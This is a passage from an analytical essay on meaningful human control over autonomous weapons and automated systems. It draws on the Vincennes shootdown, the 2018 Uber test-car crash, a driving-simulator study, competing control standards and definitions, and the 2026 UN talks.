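Himmelreich supports this with two other cases. In one, a killer uses a machine certain to kill one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but is plainly responsible. In the other, the head of a mountain rescue service sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the danger, and the climber and a ranger die. The head wanted them to survive and may have done nothing wrong, but still has to answer for taking the risk. Himmelreich thinks the weapon's commander is likewise responsible for taking a risk and not, strictly speaking, for the bombing of these soldiers. He expects most commanders to meet the other usual condition of responsibility, knowledge, because everyone knows that weapons make mistakes and armies test how often they do.

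Himmelreich's reply about responsibility is persuasive, but it gives the commander very little control. "Some target is bombed or none is" covers everything that could follow a launch, so a commander who controls that outcome controls only whether to launch. The killer has more control than the commander, because the killer's machine is sure to kill someone. But commanders often have more control than Himmelreich's argument needs, since they can reduce the risk by choosing a smaller area or a quieter hour.

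He leaves open when a commander who has to answer for the weapon also deserves blame. He applies the argument only to commanders who could have chosen not to deploy it. Sparrow's complaint also stands, because perhaps nobody answers for the particular deaths the weapon causes, whereas soldiers who shot prisoners on patrol would answer for the killings themselves.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that can track many aircraft at once, but people identified the target and the captain turned the firing key.

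The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the Vincennes case to illustrate automation bias, which it defines as a tendency to rely either too much or too little on automated systems. An operator of the Therac-25 radiation machine relied on it too little. She had seen so many cryptic error messages that she ignored them and did not notice that the machine was about to overdose a patient. In the Gulf, two nearby warships had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the Vincennes' identification because they assumed that its Aegis system gave its crew better information.

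The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis system had collected accurate data. The airliner was climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor, and the consoles showed it climbing. The crew had already labelled it an Iranian F-14 fighter, after an operator picked up a single military identification signal, possibly from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. In the last minute or so, one crew member repeatedly said that it was descending towards the ship, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

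A navy medical team attributed this to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening misperceives evidence that doesn't fit. The captain's adviser on air defence passed on the reports without looking at the console in front of him. He later said he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable rather than to the data.

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the captain's decision to fire. He heard of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision, and he effectively had less than a minute to make it. Meanwhile, he was fighting a gun battle with small Iranian boats, one of his guns had jammed, and the ship had heeled over in a sharp turn at 30 knots. He had said he would engage the aircraft at 20 nautical miles, but when it reached that point he used his power to hold fire.

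Two senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft had left a partly military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Crowe told reporters that the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to rule out an attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Because the captain thought he needed that evidence to hold fire, doubt counted in favour of firing.

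The captain had full control over whether his missiles left the ship, but he could not ensure that they stopped attackers and spared everyone else, which was the control he wanted. The crew's mistake was also a failure by subordinates he trusted. He practised "command by negation", in which subordinates go ahead unless the commander objects, so he depended heavily on what they told him.

Aegis might not have done better if it had decided by itself. The system could not identify types of aircraft, and a rule to fire at any approaching aircraft that ignored warnings would have produced the same result. Crowe recommended a more modest change, which was to mark on the large screens the captain watched whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Those screens could not show altitude as it changed.

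### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car belonging to Uber hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. Nyholm doubted that the safety driver had enough control to prevent the collision. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, allows a more exact answer.

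The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. It also could not represent a pedestrian who meant to cross the road where there was no crossing.

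With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if braking could no longer prevent the crash. The design relied on the driver to take over. She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

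The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react at 45 mph and then braked hard, at 0.7 g, would have stopped in about 60 metres. But a driver who waited for the software to recognise the danger would still have been reacting at impact. So the driver could have prevented the crash only by watching the road the whole time.

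So Nyholm's judgement needs a qualification. The driver had working brakes and probably enough time to use them, but she had stopped watching the road. Uber had made her inattention more likely. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and people who monitor a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. The company had removed the second operator from its cars, and it rarely checked its recordings of drivers' behaviour. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Simulations by Volvo suggested that this braking system might have prevented the crash or reduced its force.

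The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the cars, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time, and left the Volvo system on. These changes gave the company better control over its test cars, and most of them gave the driver no new powers.

### How control feels to a driver

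*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* tested how closely drivers' feelings of control match what they do. Twenty-four licensed drivers, aged 23 to 36, used a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. They could steer but had no pedals, and the car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h, repeatedly overtaking slower traffic on a two-way rural road.

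Each driver drove one trial manually and then eight with automation, four in each of two modes. In "haptic shared control", the driver and the automation turned the wheel together; the driver could feel the automation's force, and the automation could sense the driver's. In "traded control", the automation steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over completely, and it resumed after the driver let go. In every automated trial, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and would have hit the motorcyclist if the driver hadn't intervened.

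The researchers measured how quickly and forcefully the drivers steered, how close they came to a collision, and how often they took over. After each trial the drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10.

Under shared control, drivers reacted faster, by 1.33 standard deviations, kept a slightly larger safety margin and needed less force. The researchers had expected 15 particular links between behaviour and ratings, but found only one. When the driver and the automation pushed against each other less, drivers felt more strongly that the car understood them, although it was only following a route recorded beforehand.

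Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted later to a failure tended to report more control. The researchers suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may feel more like control. Another possible explanation is that feeling in control made drivers complacent, but this fits poorly with the results for shared control, where reactions were faster and ratings of control were higher.

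They present the results as preliminary evidence for their method because the sample was small and came from one university's students and researchers. The drivers also knew that the automation might fail, and it failed in every trial, each of which lasted under two minutes. The study therefore provides little evidence about someone who has watched a car drive well for hours. Even so, it is a reason not to accept a supervisor's feeling of control as proof of actual control.

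### When the power to intervene is real

Hepworth and colleagues draw on earlier studies to list what people usually mean by meaningful human control: trained operators with clear information, an effective way to intervene with enough time to use it, a reliable machine, and a system of accountability. This suggests that a supervisor needs time, information, competence and authority. Lacking any one of these may make the others useless.

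| Condition | Captain of the Vincennes | Driver in Tempe | Drivers in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a minute | Probably enough, for someone watching | Short, but enough to steer away |
| Information | Right on the consoles, wrong in the reports he heard | The road was in view, but she wasn't looking | A view of the road, with no warning of failures |
| Competence | Experienced, but under severe stress | Trained and experienced | A few practice trials |
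| Authority | Full | Full | Over steering, not speed |

The same person also has to meet all the conditions. Officers on the ships near the Vincennes had identified the airliner correctly, but the captain of the Vincennes, who could hold fire, had been told it was something else. He had also assumed tactical command of the two other ships, which probably made it harder for their officers to contradict him.

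A supervisor who can control any one of a machine's decisions may lack the time or information to control them all. Suppose a bank's software recommends freezing 120 accounts a day, and 12 of the recommendations are mistakes. One employee can reject any recommendation, but she has to decide on all 120 in an eight-hour day, which leaves 4 minutes for each. A proper check takes 20 minutes, so she can check 24 and has to approve the rest more or less unread. If she picks those 24 at random, she will catch 2 or 3 of the 12 mistakes on average.

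The reviewer can already reject any recommendation, so more authority wouldn't help her, but better information might. If the software marked its 24 least certain recommendations, and 10 of the 12 mistakes were among them, she could catch those 10 in the same working day. The bank could also hire four more people or freeze fewer accounts.

### Human subordinates also escape control

Someone who favours autonomous machines could reply that people are no easier to control. Soldiers misunderstand orders and sometimes disobey them, and the crew of the Vincennes told their captain the opposite of what their instruments showed. Hepworth and colleagues similarly say that control is at odds with delegation among people too. If armies may rely on people they can't fully control, it seems unfair to demand full control over machines.

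The reply is right that full control is the wrong standard. Machines also have some advantages over soldiers. Engineers can put a machine through the same simulated emergency thousands of times, which nobody can do with a lieutenant, and a machine won't misread an altitude out of fear. But showing that soldiers are imperfect doesn't show that a given machine is as controllable as a soldier. A commander has some idea of the mistakes tired or frightened people make and can watch for them. A machine may fail in a situation that no person would find difficult, as the Uber car did when its software kept reclassifying a woman with a bicycle.

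A commander may also have less chance to learn from machines' mistakes, because they can happen all at once. Suppose 50 lieutenants each make one decision a day and get 1 in 100 wrong, independently of each other. Their commander will see a mistake about every two days and can warn the others. Now suppose 50 vehicles with the same software have the same error rate, but all their errors come from a kind of decoy that the enemy uses on one day in 100. On that day all 50 vehicles fail together, before the commander can act on the first failure. A single update might then fix every vehicle, which no amount of training could do for 50 lieutenants. But engineers have to write that update, so the commander may have to stop using the vehicles until they do.

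## What human control over weapons requires

Most governments agree that people should keep control over the use of force, but they have argued at the United Nations since 2014 about what this control consists of. Their answers can be tested against two kinds of weapon already in service: munitions that search for enemy radars and guns that defend ships against missiles.

People who think that autonomy only moves human control elsewhere can accept both weapons, if somebody chose the munition's area and target type carefully enough. People who think control requires the power to intervene have to reject the munition if it has no radio link. They can accept the gun if the crew have time to stop it, which is roughly where Gubrud set the limit. People who equate control with responsiveness to human reasons will ask where the army uses the weapon. A munition that attacks every radar of a certain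 type would dive at one beside a school as readily as at one in the desert, so it could meet their standard only where such differences don't arise. To meet the same standard, the gun would have to hold fire for an airliner.

Diplomats rarely argue in these terms. The standards that campaigners, lawyers and officials have proposed since 2013 mix all three views, and it is often hard to tell whether control that a person exercises before launch would meet them.

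### Control over individual attacks

Article 36 is a British campaign group named after a treaty rule that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) credits the group with the first use of the phrase "meaningful human control", in a 2013 report on British policy. The group wanted people to have such control over individual attacks.

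The reference to individual attacks rules out orders such as telling a weapon to patrol a province for a week and destroy whatever armour it finds, because the officer has made one decision about an unknown number of attacks. The demand doesn't obviously rule out control in advance, though, since an officer who aims a guided bomb at a particular bridge has decided on that attack, even if nobody can stop the bomb. The munition is harder to classify, because launching it is a decision about a particular radar only if the officer knows that the area contains just one.

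Campaigners left "meaningful human control" undefined, partly to get governments talking. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition, the phrase might be only "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that appeared to settle the problem, and that it could lead to bad policy if diplomats put it into an agreement.

### Three components

Horowitz and Scharre found that people who use the phrase "meaningful human control" fall into two groups. The first group treats it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that armies can obey the existing laws of war. The second treats it as a new legal requirement, so a weapon that failed it would be illegal even if it could comply with every existing law. Horowitz and Scharre asked the second group what problem would remain if a weapon reliably spared civilians and kept harm proportionate.

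Human control over autonomous weapons may be needed for three reasons. Without it, there might be nobody to hold accountable when a weapon failed. Perhaps people ought to make the moral judgements in war themselves, even if a machine could make them lawfully. And a weapon that was lawful when it worked might be very dangerous when it malfunctioned, because it could attack many wrong targets before anyone noticed.

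Their own proposal has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have proper training.

Horowitz and Scharre's standard allows humans to exercise control in advance, because it requires the decision to use the weapon to be informed. They wanted a standard that fitted how armies already fight. They count a pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range as having meaningful human control, even though the pilot depends on computers.

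The munition can therefore pass if the person who launches it knows the area well, and so can the gun if its crew understand what it will shoot at and switch it on only when the threat justifies it. Whether they pass depends largely on how much knowledge is enough. The pilot has data on one particular aircraft, whereas the person who launches the munition has only a description of a type of radar and a general picture of the area, and that picture may be out of date before the munition finds anything.

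### Before, during and after an attack

Roff and Moyes (2016) tried to spell out the concept for its supporters in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for UN delegates. Moyes was the managing partner of Article 36. They begin with the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't really exercising control.

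On one account, four conditions give people more control over any technology: the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent; its user has accurate information about the aim, the technology and the setting; people act in time and timely intervention is possible; and somebody is accountable to a known standard. Armies have to secure these conditions at three stages. Before a war, designers, buyers and trainers decide how predictable a weapon will be and where soldiers may use it. During the war, commanders judge particular attacks. Afterwards, courts and armies hold people to account.

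Roff and Moyes treat the first stage as important, but not as a substitute for the second. They cite a rule in the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requiring those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions for civilians. They infer that a person must make a legal judgement about each attack, and that this person must be at the tactical level, close to the fighting. A general who approves a campaign doesn't satisfy the requirement, and a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to.

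A person also has to start the weapon while the information they are acting on is still relevant, which limits in advance how long their control can last. Suppose an officer launches a munition at noon because photographs taken at 11.30 show an empty valley. If the munition is still searching at 1.30, the photographs are two hours old, and a convoy of refugees may have entered the valley. Photographs of open sea might stay useful for longer.

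The first of two weak points is the word "attack". Roff and Moyes admit that lawyers have not fixed how far apart the targets of one attack can be or how long it can last. An officer who launches 30 munitions against the radars of a whole province could call this one attack and approve it once. If each radar counted as a separate attack, the officer would have to make 30 judgements, one about each site. Roff and Moyes fear that autonomous weapons will encourage armies to stretch the term until a single human judgement covers almost everything, and they want meaningful human control to prevent this. But a standard based on individual attacks can't prevent it until somebody defines an individual attack.

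The requirement for timely intervention is the other weak point. Because some machines will act faster than people can, it allows a person, a process or another machine to intervene, and "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. A munition that automatically destroys itself after ten minutes might therefore meet the requirement. That is a useful safeguard, but it wouldn't let anyone stop the munition from hitting a particular truck before then.

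### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

In 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tried to turn the principle into practical measures. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) wrote their joint report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. They start from what the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know, which is exactly what it will strike, and when and where. They propose three kinds of limit to reduce this uncertainty or its consequences:

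- Limits on the weapon restrict its types of target, how long and over what area it operates, and the size of its effects. They can include a way to deactivate it.
- Limits on the environment keep civilians and the weapon apart, for instance by using it only where there are no civilians or by setting up barriers and exclusion zones.
- Human supervision lets somebody watch the weapon and intervene.

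The first two kinds are mostly control in advance. A rough calculation shows how much a time limit can reduce the risk to civilian vehicles. Suppose the munition flies at 150 km/h and scans a strip of ground 2 km wide, with one civilian vehicle per 10 square kilometres. In two hours it examines up to 600 square kilometres and about 60 vehicles. If it mistakes 2% of vehicles for radar trucks, there is about a 70% chance that it makes this mistake with at least one of the 60. Limiting the search to ten minutes cuts the number of vehicles to about 5 and the risk to about 10%, with no change to the software, but it also makes the munition much less likely to find a radar.

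Limits on the environment are harder to enforce. An army can program its own weapon, but it usually can't keep people out of an area that the enemy holds. The warship has a similar problem, because few civilians are at sea but airliners fly overhead. The Vincennes was close to a civilian air corridor when it shot down an airliner.

These limits can partly make up for one another, so supervision may matter less in an empty desert than over a city. This makes the scheme more flexible than a single rule, but two armies could apply it honestly and still disagree about the munition. One might accept it because the search area is small and empty, while the other insisted that somebody be able to call the weapon off. The gun meets the limits better because it shoots mainly at missiles, near its own ship, with a crew watching.

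The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has since asked for firmer rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or that use a description of a person to identify targets. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. The paper also proposes limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it is carrying troops, but the bus may be back on its normal route by the time the weapon arrives, whereas a military radar is much less likely to have become a civilian object.

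A munition that searches for and attacks radars satisfies both of these rules, but would break both if given a new target description, such as "man carrying a rifle".

### Stricter control by default

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini think that no single level of control suits every weapon. If a person had to approve every shot, a ship's gun would often fire too late. If preset limits were enough for every weapon, an army could send a munition into a town under those limits alone. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they let the required control vary with the weapon and its use, but only within fixed principles.

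The principles require that a human being always be able to do three jobs. The first is to act as a fail-safe, helping to prevent a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. The second is to ensure that a court can hold somebody responsible for a war crime. The third is to be the moral agent who makes decisions about people's lives and property, on the view that leaving such decisions to a machine offends human dignity.

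To say how much control a weapon needs, they adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person has to approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets within a mission that people defined beforehand, and nobody is involved after that.

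By default, the stricter levels apply. States can allow less control for a particular kind of weapon and use, but only if an international agreement lists the exception and all of them are convinced that people could still do the three jobs. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this caution is justified because people know so little about how autonomous weapons will behave in battle.

The munition operates at level 5, so the default forbids it. The gun operates at level 4 and is also forbidden until states agree on an exception, although it would be a strong candidate for one. This is awkward because such defences are already widespread, and few countries would switch them off while diplomats negotiated. But the default requires those who want less control to justify it. Without it, armies could deploy a weapon first and wait for others to show that it was dangerous.

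The levels record who acts at which point, but not how well. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve each target on a computer's list is formally at level 3, but Schwarz would say that this officer controls very little. Amoroso and Tamburrini's first principle addresses this problem, because a person who approves targets without checking them is a poor fail-safe. But a state that wanted to comply only formally could still cite the level.

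### The two weapons under each standard

None of these standards comes with a ruling on the two weapons, so the entries below are judgements about typical designs.

| Standard | Does it accept control in advance? | Searching munition | Defensive gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | For an attack that a person has specifically decided on | Passes only if the launcher knows which radar it will hit | Passes if the crew can judge each incoming raid |
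| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes, if the decision is informed | Passes over a well-known area | Passes with a trained crew |
| Roff and Moyes | Yes, for one attack and while the information is current | May pass on a short search with an automatic cut-off | Passes if something can stop it in time |
| SIPRI and the Red Cross | Yes, usually along with other limits | Doubtful, because nobody can supervise it | Passes away from civilian aircraft |
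| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Only if states have agreed on an exception | Forbidden | Forbidden without an exception, but a strong candidate for one |

All five allow for some control in advance. They differ on how much a person has to know and decide before launch, and on whether anything can substitute for being able to stop the weapon. Under the first four, whether an army may use the munition depends more on where and how long it searches than on its design. That is sensible, but compliance is difficult to verify, because an inspector can count munitions in a warehouse but can't easily find out how long each one searched or what the person who launched it knew about the area.

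### How definitions decide the question

A government can also avoid these standards by defining an autonomous weapon so narrowly that its own weapons don't count. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared official definitions from states and from organisations such as NATO and the Red Cross. They found that the definitions focus on different features and so lead to different legal and ethical approaches, which makes it harder to agree on rules.

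The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon solely by whether it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The American definition is similar but covers only the period after activation. A Dutch definition from 2017 adds that nobody can stop the attack after launch, and a British one from 2011 requires the system to understand higher-level intent. In 2018 China proposed several conditions, among them that people have no control throughout the task, that they cannot stop the weapon, and that it learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

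The UN's expert group adopted its own wording on 4 September 2026. This wording covers weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

| Definition | Is the searching munition autonomous? | Is the defensive gun autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | Yes | Yes |
| United States, 2023 | Yes | Yes, but exempt from senior approval |
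| Netherlands, 2017 | Yes | No, because the crew can stop it |
| Britain, 2011 | No | No |
| China, 2018 | No, because it follows a fixed rule | No |
| UN experts, 2026 | Yes | Probably, if it can fire on crewed aircraft |

China has said that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its definition of such weapons is so narrow that the ban would cover neither of these weapons, and perhaps none that any army would want, since few commanders would buy a weapon that nobody could stop and that learned in unexpected ways. The Dutch definition has a milder form of the problem, because it excludes the gun on the grounds that the crew can stop it, even though they may be too slow to prevent the first wrong shot. Under both definitions, the ability to stop a weapon is enough to exclude it, even if that ability may be useless in practice.

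Taddeo and Blanchard therefore leave human control out of their definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that can identify, select or attack targets without another agent intervening, whether or not humans control it. This seems right, because the rules are supposed to determine whether people control a weapon adequately, and the definition shouldn't already decide that. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN experts, took the same approach on one important point. It allowed a weapon to count as autonomous even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets, so a state couldn't avoid the rules by pointing to limits it had set in advance.

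A wide definition can cover too much. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari examines the wording of September 2026. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon, so they would have left out a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said the new phrase, "operating together", meant the same. Sari doubts this, because different parts of a network of sensors and software may find, check and strike each target. Anything capable of contributing might then count as part of the weapon, and states might have to legally review equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon. That could be a burden, but the new wording could also cover the software that puts targets on a commander's list, which the Pentagon's definition misses.

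### American policy

Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". The Congressional Research Service explains that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but don't have to operate it by hand. The appropriate level of judgment can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the circumstances.

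The American standard therefore accepts control in advance more readily than most of the others. The munition can meet it if senior officials approve the weapon, testing shows that it works as intended, and the commander picks a suitable time and area. The gun can meet it without the senior officials' approval.

Defenders of the directive can say that it regulates the decisions people actually make, which don't include steering every missile. Its weakness is that the army using a weapon also decides how much human judgement is appropriate. The directive makes officials answer for their approvals, but it gives outsiders few standards for judging those approvals.

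The president's order of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. The version then in force dated from January 2023. The definition in the Senate committee's draft would be stricter for some weapons. A munition with no radio link can't supply the monitoring data the draft calls for, even if officials counted a self-destruct timer as a means of termination.

### The wording in the UN talks

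The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states and five protocols on particular weapons. Since 2024 a Group of Governmental Experts has been writing elements for a possible new instrument. Its draft replaced the campaigners' phrase with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American "judgment" with the campaigners' "control" and lets the amount required vary with the context. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that an earlier version would have prohibited weapons that operated without such judgement and control. In September 2025 delegates were still arguing over what the phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

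By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS, the expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, had provisionally agreed that states need such judgement and control to keep these weapons within international law. States "should" ensure it by several measures:

- keeping the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human being assessing the legal obligations
- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
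- preventing a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including by learning while in use
- making sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself
- keeping it within a defined perimeter and restricting it to military objects

Most of this sets bounds in advance. Because the draft measure said "and/or", a self-destruct timer is enough for the munition. If it had said "and", people would have needed a way to deactivate every weapon in time, and a munition with no radio link would have failed the requirement. The measure on learning doesn't affect the munition, which follows a fixed rule. The draft separately forbade using any weapon whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires, which could still rule out a long search over a busy area.

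The gun also fits the draft, but less neatly than one might expect. A low limit on engagements could leave a ship defenceless against a large salvo of missiles, so the commander would have to set the limit high.

The text became weaker during 2026. The July draft kept a requirement for human judgement and control, with four specific measures, but the ICRC complained that it had lost the restriction to objects that are military by nature and had never included a ban on targeting people. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. The South Korean news magazine 한겨레21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that wording on human control and protection had been dropped. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the progress states had made but was still a sufficient basis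 for negotiating a treaty.

### Reasons for and against binding rules

Russia argues that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms and largely favours leaving each state to impose its own controls in line with the laws of war, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). In a 2018 paper for the same talks, the United States also argued that autonomous functions could reduce harm to civilians, for example by making weapons more accurate.

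These are serious arguments. The laws of war do apply to every weapon, and an army that launches the munition over a crowded town may already be breaking them. A treaty with a wide definition could restrict defences that save sailors' lives. Rules written today could suit today's software badly, and a state that obeyed them might be at a disadvantage against an enemy that didn't. A radio link, for instance, is of little use if the enemy can jam it.

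Most governments at the talks reply that nobody wrote the existing laws with automated targeting in mind. Those laws require people to take precautions in each attack, and Roff and Moyes show how an army could define an attack so broadly that the duty meant very little. If each state decides what is appropriate, it can also lower its standard during a war, when the pressure to use such weapons is greatest. The Red Cross adds that weapons designed to target people could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals, and that states are more likely to agree on limits before that happens.

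The objection that existing law is sufficient is stronger against a treaty that would only repeat that law than against the two rules the Red Cross wants. At present an army may lawfully use an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers, or against a bus carrying them, if it can do so within the general rules. The proposed rules would remove that case-by-case judgement. States that trust their own commanders and software will see this as a drawback, but it will seem the purpose of a treaty to states that distrust the commanders and software of others.

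The American argument about accuracy is also weaker against limits on targets, time and area than against a complete ban on autonomous weapons. More accurate weapons may well spare civilians, and a ban would give up that benefit. Limits would give up only some of it, since restricting how long a weapon can search, for example, doesn't make it less accurate.

### The November 2026 conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention's decisions require consensus, so any member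 can block them.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened within a week. Løvold favours a treaty and blames both countries. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and another passage suggested the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

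At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 a.m. the text contained neither, and the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

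The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write it. States will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, and pointed out that consensus had ruled out an immediate mandate for a treaty. The Red Cross said it regretted the result. Schwarz called it a "damp squib" that threatened human control.

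The ambassador's view has some merit, because the experts have a mandate to produce a text and the draft they started from contains real limits on time, area and targets. But Russia or the United States can still block any binding version, and each has an incentive to weaken the limits first in case the text does become binding.

Løvold concludes that states wanting a treaty will have to write it outside the convention. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, after talks under the same convention had produced only partial restrictions. Such a treaty could require a radio link, ban weapons that target people, or adopt Amoroso and Tamburrini's default with an exception for ships' guns. It would bind only the states that joined. The United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty, and if they also stayed out of this one, they could keep using searching munitions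 under limits they set themselves.
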